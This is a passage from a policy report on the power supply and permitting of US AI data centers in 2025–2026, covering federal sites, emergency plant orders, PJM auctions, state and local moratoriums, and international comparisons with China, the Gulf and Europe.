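Trump's replacement order kept the idea of using federal sites but dropped the clean-power requirement. It covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with their power plants, lines and equipment. It directed agencies to create new NEPA exclusions and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a NEPA review. This presumption probably helps few large data centers, since most are privately financed.

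In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites for AI data centers, aiming to have them operating by the end of 2027. It then chose four to offer first, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Its largest project so far is at a fifth site, a former uranium plant near Portsmouth, Ohio.

| Site | Plan | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW campus with more than 9 GW of gas plants | First 800 MW expected in 2028 |
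| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen in July, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW data center with 2 GW of on-site power | Developer chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two tracts totaling 245 acres | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Aalo and Crusoe's 10 MW reactor demonstration with AI computing | Planned for 2027 |

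The Department of Energy asked for data-center proposals at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and received some. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had decided to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. The department gave no other reason for scaling back at Oak Ridge.

World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) says the South Carolina data center would start on gas and move to advanced reactors later. The project will therefore face the usual wait for turbines, even if the lease talks go quickly.

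Paducah has land, water and spare transmission capacity, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department chose developers eight months after requesting offers. State regulators still have to approve the power agreement, and the developers expect to finish five years after their selection. The federal land is also contaminated, and the department expects the cleanup, which includes a large plume of contaminated groundwater, to last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

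Portsmouth is the best test of whether federal land saves time. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, announced a data center campus there in March 2026, and OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of it for 20 years. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported that SB Energy's permit filings cover multiple data centers and power plants on a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. SB Energy already had options to buy that land. If it builds there first, the offer of federal land won't have shortened the wait for the first phase.

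The first 800 MW will come mostly from the existing grid. That would be very fast for a site of this size, probably because the old enrichment plant used so much electricity that the area already has large power lines. The rest of the campus needs new power plants and more than $4 billion of transmission.

Ohio still controls much of the schedule. Its power siting board was considering the first gas plant (1.7 GW) in November and set a public hearing for December 10, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026). Analysts in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) see more pitfalls than promise in the full gas project, which at 9.2 GW would be larger than any existing American power plant.

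### Keeping old plants open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run during an emergency. An order can last up to 90 days, and the department can renew it. Past administrations mostly used this power during storms and heat waves. In May 2025 the department began using it to stop plants from retiring, starting with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before it was due to close.

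By the end of 2025 the orders covered about 4.3 GW of maximum output:

- Campbell, 1,420 MW
- two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, 760 MW
- a coal unit at Centralia in Washington State, 730 MW
- three coal units in Indiana, about 950 MW
- a coal unit at Craig in Colorado, about 450 MW

The Craig unit was broken when its order arrived, so the total overstates how much power the grid could use immediately. Only Eddystone is in PJM's territory, and its maximum output equals 11 percent of PJM's July 2026 capacity shortfall.

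No other federal measure preserved as much capacity as quickly as the 90-day orders. But they are a poor basis for connecting a data center that will run for 20 years, and no AI campus appears to have gotten power earlier because of one. They mainly reduce the risk of blackouts for customers already on the grid.

They're also expensive. Campbell's owner reported a cost of $80 million through September 2025, after subtracting what the plant earned from selling electricity. That is roughly $450 per megawatt per day, compared with the $325 maximum in PJM's July auction. FERC allowed the owner to recover the cost from customers across much of the Midwest.

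Michigan's attorney general, two other states and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in federal court. They argue that a planned retirement isn't an emergency, since the utility and its regulators had spent years arranging replacement power. The department replies that it can act before a shortage begins, and that demand has grown since those plans were made. That is reasonable for a region short of capacity, but renewing the same order every 90 days is harder to justify, because ordinary planning is supposed to handle lasting shortages.

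### Money for transmission

The Department of Energy started its Speed to Power program in September 2025 to find and support large transmission and generation projects. In 2026 it offered about $1.9 billion, mainly for upgrades such as reconductoring, which puts higher-capacity wires on existing towers. Reconductoring avoids most of the disputes over new routes, so it can add capacity in a few years. The department also guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of lines in five states, which the Biden administration had tentatively approved.

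The Department of Energy has also withdrawn support from at least one major new line. In July 2025 it canceled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, an 800-mile line designed to carry up to 5 GW from Kansas toward the East. The department said the project was unlikely to meet the loan conditions and didn't need federal support. The upgrades should help some data centers late in the decade, but the program is too new to have shortened any particular project's wait.

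### PJM's emergency purchase

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called on PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants and charge data centers for them. The auction would offer developers contracts of up to 15 years. PJM's regular auction guarantees a price for only one year, which makes it hard to borrow money for a plant.

PJM responded with the backstop purchase. FERC largely accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months to settle several issues, including who pays. Under the amended plan, PJM would take bids from March 1 to 28, 2027, and post the results on May 10, almost 16 months after the White House and governors made their request. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt per day, 71 percent more than the July auction's maximum.

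At that price, covering the 6,831 MW shortfall would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or about $128 million using Jefferies' lower figure of 630 MW.

The purchase will come too late for most new plants to help in the year it was designed for, which starts in June 2028, less than 13 months after the results. Even small gas turbines take longer than that, so only batteries, upgrades and projects already well under way could be ready. The long contracts could still get plants built for 2029 and later.

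Charging data centers is also difficult because PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity to retail customers, based on how much large-load demand had grown in each zone. States would then have to make sure those companies passed the cost to the data centers. PJM said the plan's success depended on states doing so, Howland reported.

### Whether the companies' pledge binds them

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build or buy the new power their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary and has no penalties. Regulators still decide what a data center pays, through utility rates and contracts.

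A dispute in Wisconsin shows how little the pledge settles, because everyone involved agrees that Microsoft should pay its share but not on what that share is. Microsoft told FERC it was "fully committed" to covering its infrastructure costs but objected to the contracts that the local utility and its affiliated transmission company had drawn up. Utility Dive reported that, according to Microsoft, the terms could charge it twice, give the transmission company a windfall if Microsoft left early, and still leave households exposed to some of the cost. The two companies said their terms would protect other customers. State regulators called the contracts an improvement that needed more work.

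The pledge may have influenced new projects. The Energy Department says Paducah's plants and batteries would supply more power than the campus needs, and OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for all the grid upgrades in Ohio. Daly reported that the permitting bill would force data centers to pay for the extra electricity they use, which would give customers a legal protection that the pledge doesn't provide.

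### Objections over the environment and legal durability

The first gas plant at Portsmouth could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants, including those that form smog and soot, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). About 54 percent of people living within three miles have low incomes, and the county has one of the highest cancer rates in Ohio. Critics fear that shorter reviews will miss harms like these. The state's air permit can limit the smog and soot, but it doesn't replace a study of the whole project.

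Tribal groups objected that the permitting bill would weaken the government's duty to consult them, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)* by the news tracker More Than Just Parks. Supporters answer that the bill keeps important protections and that slow reviews delay clean energy too. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*, found that clean-energy advocates favored the deal and some environmentalists were skeptical. Both sides have a point, since a faster process would help both transmission for wind farms and pipelines for gas plants.

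Developers worry that a president's favors may not last. Biden's order lasted six months, and Paducah's developers expect to finish in 2031, two years after the next president takes office. A signed lease or a law is much harder to undo than an executive order, so the permitting bill should give investors more confidence. But a law can't make an unwilling agency move quickly. When the Senate deal was announced, Democrats were still asking how it would stop the administration from blocking wind and solar projects. Gas developers could face the same problem under a different president.

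## What states and localities speed up or block

Federal agencies can lease land and speed up their own reviews, but states and localities can still hold up a campus or its power supply. Until mid-2026, local opposition mainly stopped projects at an early stage and barely changed how much capacity would open that year. Restrictions have since reached Texas and Northern Virginia, where many projects are well advanced, and could delay campuses due in 2027 and later.

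### The powers they hold

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do to a project |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Counties, cities and townships | Refuse the site or require a public vote on it |
| Moratorium | Local governments and some states | Freeze applications or permits while officials write new rules |
| Siting of plants and lines | Mostly states | Approve, reroute or refuse the power supply |
| Tax exemptions | States and localities | Lower the cost of chips, equipment and property |
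| Large-load tariffs | State utility commissions | Set what a data center must pay its utility, and for how long |

Some zoning rules allow data centers automatically, which means county staff must approve any plan that meets the written standards. In September 2026, Prince William County, Virginia, voted unanimously to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). In July, its supervisors had refused a planning change for a data center development of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026).

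A state's siting decision can also hold up data centers in a neighboring state. PJM wanted a 67-mile transmission line across Maryland in service by June 2027, partly to serve demand in Northern Virginia. Maryland regulators scheduled their decision for February 2027, which leaves almost no time to build the line by June.

### How a large-load tariff works

AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 because requests had exceeded the capacity of its power lines. In July 2025, state regulators approved a special tariff (a utility's published rates and terms) for new data centers above 25 MW. These customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. Customers must also show that they can afford the payments, and they owe an exit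 fee if they cancel.

Suppose a company reserves 1,000 MW, and the utility charges $10,000 per megawatt per month for the use of its lines. If the campus draws only 600 MW, the company still pays for 850:

850 MW × $10,000 × 12 months = $102 million a year

Without the minimum, the customer would pay $72 million a year instead of $102 million, and other customers might have to cover the $30 million difference. Over eight years at full size, the minimum payments total $816 million. An exit fee equal to three years of these payments would be $306 million. A developer with no tenant would hesitate to reserve 1 GW on those terms, whereas the $100,000 study fee in Texas is easy to pay.

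AEP Ohio said requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW after the tariff took effect. The drop suggests that over half of the original demand was speculative or could go elsewhere, though the totals don't show how much fell into each group. Large technology companies had opposed the tariff, arguing that it singled out data centers. But it ended a freeze of more than two years, so it probably helped the companies that were ready to build.

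Such terms can also give a utility a lot of power over its customers. PowerHouse Hillwood, a developer in Illinois, accuses the utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a data center project after a dispute over when a security deposit was due, Utility Dive reports. The developer has sued and wants standard contract terms like those that already protect power plants.

### The moratoriums of 2026

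Maine nearly passed the first statewide moratorium on data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it would have blocked one in a town that had lost its mill, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year in state permits for new large data centers while regulators write standards for energy, water and the environment. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion, which is less than the cost of building 1 GW in Virginia. Most of the largest AI campuses had already gone to other states.

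On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid until officials had audited them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand (ABC13, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). BloombergNEF analysts estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

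The pause also interrupted Batch Zero, the group study of large loads. ERCOT has said it will miss the April 9, 2027 deadline for the results and hasn't set a new one, Utility Dive reports. Analysts at Jefferies expect the next legislative session could add more delay. Many Texas projects can still proceed because the order doesn't cover them, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). A campus that stays off the state's grid doesn't need ERCOT to approve a connection.

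At least 81 cities and counties had moratoriums by August, according to a National League of Cities database that Utility Dive cites. The most important moratorium came later in Loudoun County, the center of Northern Virginia's data center market, where supervisors voted on November 17 to pause approvals of data centers and electrical substations. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports that the pause will last a year, while Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports ten months. Including substations makes the pause more serious, since a finished data center may be unable to open without one.

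In September the Loudoun board put off a harsher proposal that would have stopped 23 projects already in line, according to *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026).

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

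Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio cities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five places, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers. Some of the seven votes in Illinois were only advisory. Most of these places are small, and a city's ban usually applies only within the city limits, so a developer may be able to build just outside.

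The results could matter more by influencing state politicians. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned data centers, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, face new risk after the midterm elections, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). That figure includes projects that might never have been built anyway, and the new officials may not restrict the rest.

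### Lawsuits by developers and residents

A temporary moratorium is hard to overturn under the federal constitution. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Developers have a better chance under state law. Virginia's highest court struck down a Fairfax County freeze on site plans in 1975 because the state hadn't given counties that power. Loudoun's pause could face a similar challenge if it covers projects the county's zoning already allows.

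Developers have also challenged individual refusals in court. In 2025, local officials in Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a 1.4 GW campus. The developer and landowners sued, claiming the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use, and the township settled. Fortune (2026) reported that construction on the $16 billion project began weeks after the vote against it.

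Residents can win in court too. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a 2,100-acre data center development in Prince William County, because the county hadn't given proper public notice. Compass, one of the project's two developers, later withdrew.

### How much capacity opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its figures appear in its own *Q1 2026*, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and Fortune's report. The data service Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations. Its figures appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a third count,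 by Relae.

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| | January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, canceled | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| | January to September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion |
| Relae, canceled | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

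Heatmap puts cancellations from July to September at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure, so the totals depend heavily on each tracker's methods. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

Dollars convert to gigawatts only roughly. At $11 billion per gigawatt, Song and colleagues' low-end figure for Virginia, $260 billion would pay for about 24 GW. Some announcements also include the chips, which would make the canceled capacity much smaller. Heatmap says cancellations in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded those of all 2025 in dollars, so the 4.7 GW canceled in 2025 was worth less than about $130 billion. At that ratio, $260 billion would be at least 9 GW. Between 9 and 24 GW is only about 1 or 2 percent of the country's large-load requests, but it is large compared with the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected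 to open in 2026.

Most of that capacity wasn't close to opening. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that moratoriums overwhelmingly fell in places with no advanced projects. Maine had less than 5 MW planned, and the four Indiana counties with moratoriums had nothing past an early stage. The canceled projects they examined elsewhere usually had no equipment on order and no grid connection agreement. Data Center Watch's totals are consistent with this because they count such projects together with financed ones, and delays together with cancellations.

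But Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote before the orders in New York, Texas and Loudoun County. The New York order fits their argument, but the other two don't. The 17 Texas loads awaiting only final approval would eventually draw 6.6 GW. Adding Oracle's 2.45 GW campus in New Mexico gives about 9 GW of advanced projects that state decisions have delayed or could delay. This figure covers only those projects because nobody publishes a national total for financed ones. It also overstates the immediate loss, because the Texas loads would take about five years to reach full power and the audit may delay them by only a few months.

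### Whether blocked projects move or disappear

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large companies rarely give up when a community resists. The companies often withdraw before the formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a refusal, and then redesign the project or move it to another site they own. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 barely changed while cancellations were rising, which suggests that other sites made up for the losses or that the forecast never included the canceled projects.

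None of the trackers' published totals shows how many canceled projects moved to new sites, so the share that moves is unknown. Amazon dropped a contested site in Loudoun County in October (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). A company with as many sites as Amazon can put the same chips elsewhere, but a small developer with a single piece of land probably can't.

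Moving can also take years, since Knuhtsen and colleagues say that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center. A company that starts over in December 2026 might therefore not open its data center until 2031, unless the second site already has power. Relocation is better at preventing a permanent loss of capacity than at preventing a delay, and it gets harder as more places write restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found that local and state governments increasingly do this.

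### What welcoming states offer

More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. If a company spends $30 billion on chips for a 1 GW campus, a 6 percent exemption saves it $1.8 billion. At Newkirk and colleagues' rental prices, the campus would earn that much in about six weeks. So a state that can supply power two months sooner may have more to offer than one with a tax break.

Louisiana created a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2024. In August 2025, its regulators approved three gas plants with about 2.3 GW of capacity for a Meta campus, less than a year after the utility applied. Consumer groups objected that Meta's contract would end long before the plants wore out, which could leave other customers paying for them.

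In August 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro issued an order offering faster state permits to data centers above 25 MW that bring new power supplies and pay all the grid costs they cause, Utility Dive reports. Firm clean sources must supply 10 percent of the power at first, rising to 32 percent by 2035. The state won't consider other developers' applications until they have all their local permits. The order may slow speculative projects more than it speeds up serious ones, which still have to wait for turbines.

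### Residents' reasons and the evidence on bills

Voters who backed the November measures were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Secrecy has added to the distrust, and Shapiro's order bars Pennsylvania agencies from signing confidentiality agreements with developers. The industry replies that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and that blocking them helps China. Data centers provide about a third of Loudoun County's local revenue, but its supervisors still voted for a pause.

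The strength of the objection over water varies by site. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that most data centers there use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more. Pollution is a stronger objection where a campus burns gas on site, as in Memphis. Fortune (2026) cites a projection that the environmental and health costs of AI infrastructure could reach $25 billion a year nationally. People living near the plants would bear more than their share of the health costs.

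Studies cited in the same Fortune article project that data centers will raise wholesale power costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up half of the average household's bill, that household would pay about $50 to $245 more a year.

Some customers are already paying more for electricity. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the region's $14.7 billion capacity cost for 2025 to existing and expected data centers. Spread evenly over the roughly 800 billion kWh the region uses in a year, the $9.3 billion comes to about $10 a month for an average household.

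The industry can point to a finding by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle that between 2019 and 2024, before supplies became so tight, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. A new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants, which lowers everyone's share as long as the grid has room, but it can raise prices for everyone once the region needs new plants. Tariffs like AEP Ohio's make data centers pay for the lines they reserve but don't protect households from higher capacity prices, which suppliers across the region pass on to their customers.

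## How other countries compare

China has more than enough electricity for its AI data centers but too few advanced chips. The Gulf states have fuel and money, but they need American licenses to buy chips, and the Iran war has damaged data centers there. European countries mostly struggle to connect large sites to the grid. A delay in the United States would therefore probably move some later deployment abroad, while most frontier training would stay.

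The most useful comparison of waiting times comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It estimates how long a major developer takes to get from project approval to running chips, using either the grid or on-site power. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so countries with slow planning look faster than they are.

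They also modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. For an American site, a one-year delay costs about $550 million over the site's life, or 5.5 percent of its value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. The wait therefore usually matters more than the power price. The table includes their estimates of the wait for the countries where they published one. The electricity prices in the table are a rough guide, because large data centers often negotiate their own contracts.

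| Country | Typical wait | Who can overrule delay | Industrial power price | AI capacity | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 months | No single authority | About 9 cents per kWh | About 75 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025 | Grid connections, local refusals |
| China | 8 to 24 months to build, but 3 to 5 years for a new substation | Central government | Under 6 cents in subsidized hubs | About 14 percent in 2025 | Advanced chips |
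| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 months before the war | Government, through state-owned utilities | Low, set by the state | First 200 MW due in 2026, 5 GW planned | Chip licenses, war |
| Saudi Arabia | No good estimate | Government | Low, set by the state | Over 6 GW planned | Chip licenses, war |
| Ireland | No good estimate | Energy regulator sets the terms | Among the highest in the EU | Small (EU total under 5 percent) | Supply at the peak, lines around Dublin |
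| Netherlands | Into the 2030s in congested areas | Regulator sets priorities | Well above the US | Small | Power lines |
| France | 2 to 3 years | Government, at preselected sites | Above the US | Small, with gigawatt campuses planned | Construction time |
| Britain | 34 months | Ministers, on planning refusals | Among the highest in the developed world | Small, with at least 6 GW wanted by 2030 | Grid connections |
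| South Korea | 40 months | Government, after appeals | About 13 cents | No major site publicly known | Power lines |

### China

Chinese officials plan data centers and the power grid together. Since 2022, the Eastern Data, Western Computing program has steered new data centers toward eight national hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap land, wind and sun. New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80 percent of their power from green sources, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. The five-year energy plan released in June 2026 treats computing as a load that planners should connect directly to clean power. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Damien Ma (2026) thinks Beijing wants data centers to use up surplus wind and solar power.

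State-owned grid companies can build toward these hubs before customers arrive. They plan to spend more than $746 billion from 2026 to 2030, a 40 percent increase, according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The report also found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under 12 months. China has more than 24 GW of data centers of all kinds, with about 20 GW more scheduled and another 30 GW announced. The comparable American figure for the end of 2026 is 56 GW.

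In November 2025, China began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese-made chips, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. The subsidy helps to offset the extra power those chips need. Rui Ma, in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, published figures that show how far it goes. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 1.87 picojoules per calculation, compared with 0.81 for Nvidia's GB200. Subsidized power in the hubs costs about 5.6 cents per kWh, and American industry pays about 9.1:

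(1.87 × 5.6) ÷ (0.81 × 9.1) ≈ 1.42

The Chinese operator still pays about 42 percent more for the electricity used in each calculation, but can afford it because power is a small part of the cost of AI computing. The shortage of chips is much harder to fix with a subsidy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China's AI chip production in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of America's.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment that four AI buildings there can power 286 MW of computing hardware. Three were running by November, with chips equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the true number could be between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity. If Horinger's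 four buildings are equal in size, the site gets about 380 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,200. China could easily supply three times the power to make up the difference, but it would also need far more chips.

Damien Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Some of that gap exists because Chinese companies also rely on state-backed data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the roughly 60 largest AI sites in Epoch AI's data are in China.

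### Whether energy is a "solved problem" in China

Rui Ma popularized this claim in August 2025 after touring Chinese AI hubs, where people told her that energy was a "solved problem". According to *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), Ma doesn't consider herself an energy expert, but David Fishman, who is one, told Roytburg much the same. He said China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent on American grids.

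That comparison probably overstates China's advantage. Such a large margin makes sense only if it counts plants at their maximum output, and wind and solar, which make up nearly half of China's capacity, often produce less than that. Xu and Wong report in *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained* that China also had regional outages from 2020 to 2022. A large national margin therefore didn't guarantee power everywhere, though supply has been stable since then.

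The national totals are still very favorable. Chinese data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, and the head of the energy agency expects them to use 800 TWh by 2030, according to China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan*. China's total electricity use is more than 10,000 TWh a year and has been growing by about 500 TWh a year. Data centers would account for about a quarter of that growth, adding an average of 126 TWh a year. China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026).

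China left an estimated 360 TWh of clean electricity unused in the first half of 2026, according to Buckton (2026), in *China's clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid*. That is more than twice what its data centers used in all of 2025. But much of it was available at the wrong hours or in places without enough power lines.

Getting power to a particular site can be difficult even in China. Zhao and colleagues report that computing makes up 26 percent of the grid load in Datong, a northern coal city. A large data center takes 8 to 24 months to build, but a new substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and construct. A developer who picks an area with a crowded grid could therefore wait about as long as one in the United States.

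Planners have also overbuilt. Provincial officials competed to attract data centers, and some western sites ended up using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, according to The Strategist. Everlyn and colleagues say vacancy is high even though AI capacity is short, because the industry built many of its older sites for small customers.

Flexible demand has also proved difficult. China's May 2026 action plan encourages data centers to shift work to hours when power is plentiful. At one site in Inner Mongolia, the operator trains models around midday, when solar output peaks. But a grid engineer quoted by China Policy says most such projects are still experiments because the payments rarely cover the risk to computing. Grid companies also object to direct deals between data centers and renewable plants, which could reduce their revenue, according to To Vima (2026).

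China appears to have enough energy for the chips it can expect to get this decade, as long as companies are willing to build where the power is. If it got many more chips, substations in the crowded regions could limit the buildout.

### The Gulf

The UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion. Its first 200 MW was due in 2026 and, as of late October, was still expected that year (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)). Nobody appears to have announced that it is running.

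Saudi Arabia is less far along. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW and says the work is on schedule, according to the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In September Humain was looking for an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for only a small part of the planned capacity.

Both countries have cheap gas and strong sun, but these campuses are very large relative to their grids. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If the two countries' 11 GW of campuses ran constantly, they would use about 96 TWh a year, or 12 percent of the roughly 800 TWh that all the Gulf states generated in 2023.

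The UAE plans to supply its campus with nuclear, solar and gas power. Abu Dhabi is also building 5.2 GW of solar panels with very large batteries, which should deliver a steady 1 GW. Supplying the whole campus that way would take about 26 GW of panels, so gas will probably supply much of its power.

The United States controls access to the chips, and in return for it the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI's site in Abilene uses a little over 200 MW for 100,000 similar chips. At that rate, G42's 35,000 would need about 70 MW, so this approval alone would fill only about a third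 of the campus's first 200 MW.

The war with Iran began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's military named Stargate UAE as a possible target. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says officials now expect to finish the project's first phase with added protection but spread the rest across the country, partly underground. G42 says work is going as planned. A scattered campus would be harder to destroy but less attractive for training runs that need several gigawatts in one place.

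Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how much the war could cost a data center in the UAE:

- **A short war** delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10 percent and adds yearly insurance of 0.5 percent of the investment. The UAE falls from 3.5 percent ahead of the United States to 1.7 percent behind.
- **A long war** delays construction by a year, raises building costs by 20 percent and doubles the insurance. The UAE ends up 7.8 percent behind.

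Even the second case may be too mild. The same paper cites an insurance quote from after the fighting started of $5 million for $100 million of war coverage, or 5 percent. If insurers kept charging that much, few private investors would build there without a government guarantee. Epoch AI concluded in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

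### Europe and South Korea

Very little AI capacity is running in Europe. As of June 2026, all the major AI data centers that companies had publicly reported there appeared to have less combined computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The European Union wants to support up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, roughly the number the Abilene site was running by December 2025. The EU received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but nobody had started construction a year later.

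**Ireland** has the strictest general rule. Data centers used 22 percent of its electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and existing contracts could raise that to 31 percent by 2034. The energy regulator now requires new data centers to add renewable supply and to provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power they request from the grid, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Grid operators must also consider whether the site is in a congested part of the grid.

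Ireland's regulator can require data center developers to provide their own turbines or batteries because it oversees the whole power system. In the US, FERC blocked a comparable plan from PJM, saying the matter belonged to the states. The Irish rule gives developers a way to build around Dublin again, after they had been largely shut out, but they now have to compete with other buyers for turbines and batteries that are in short supply.

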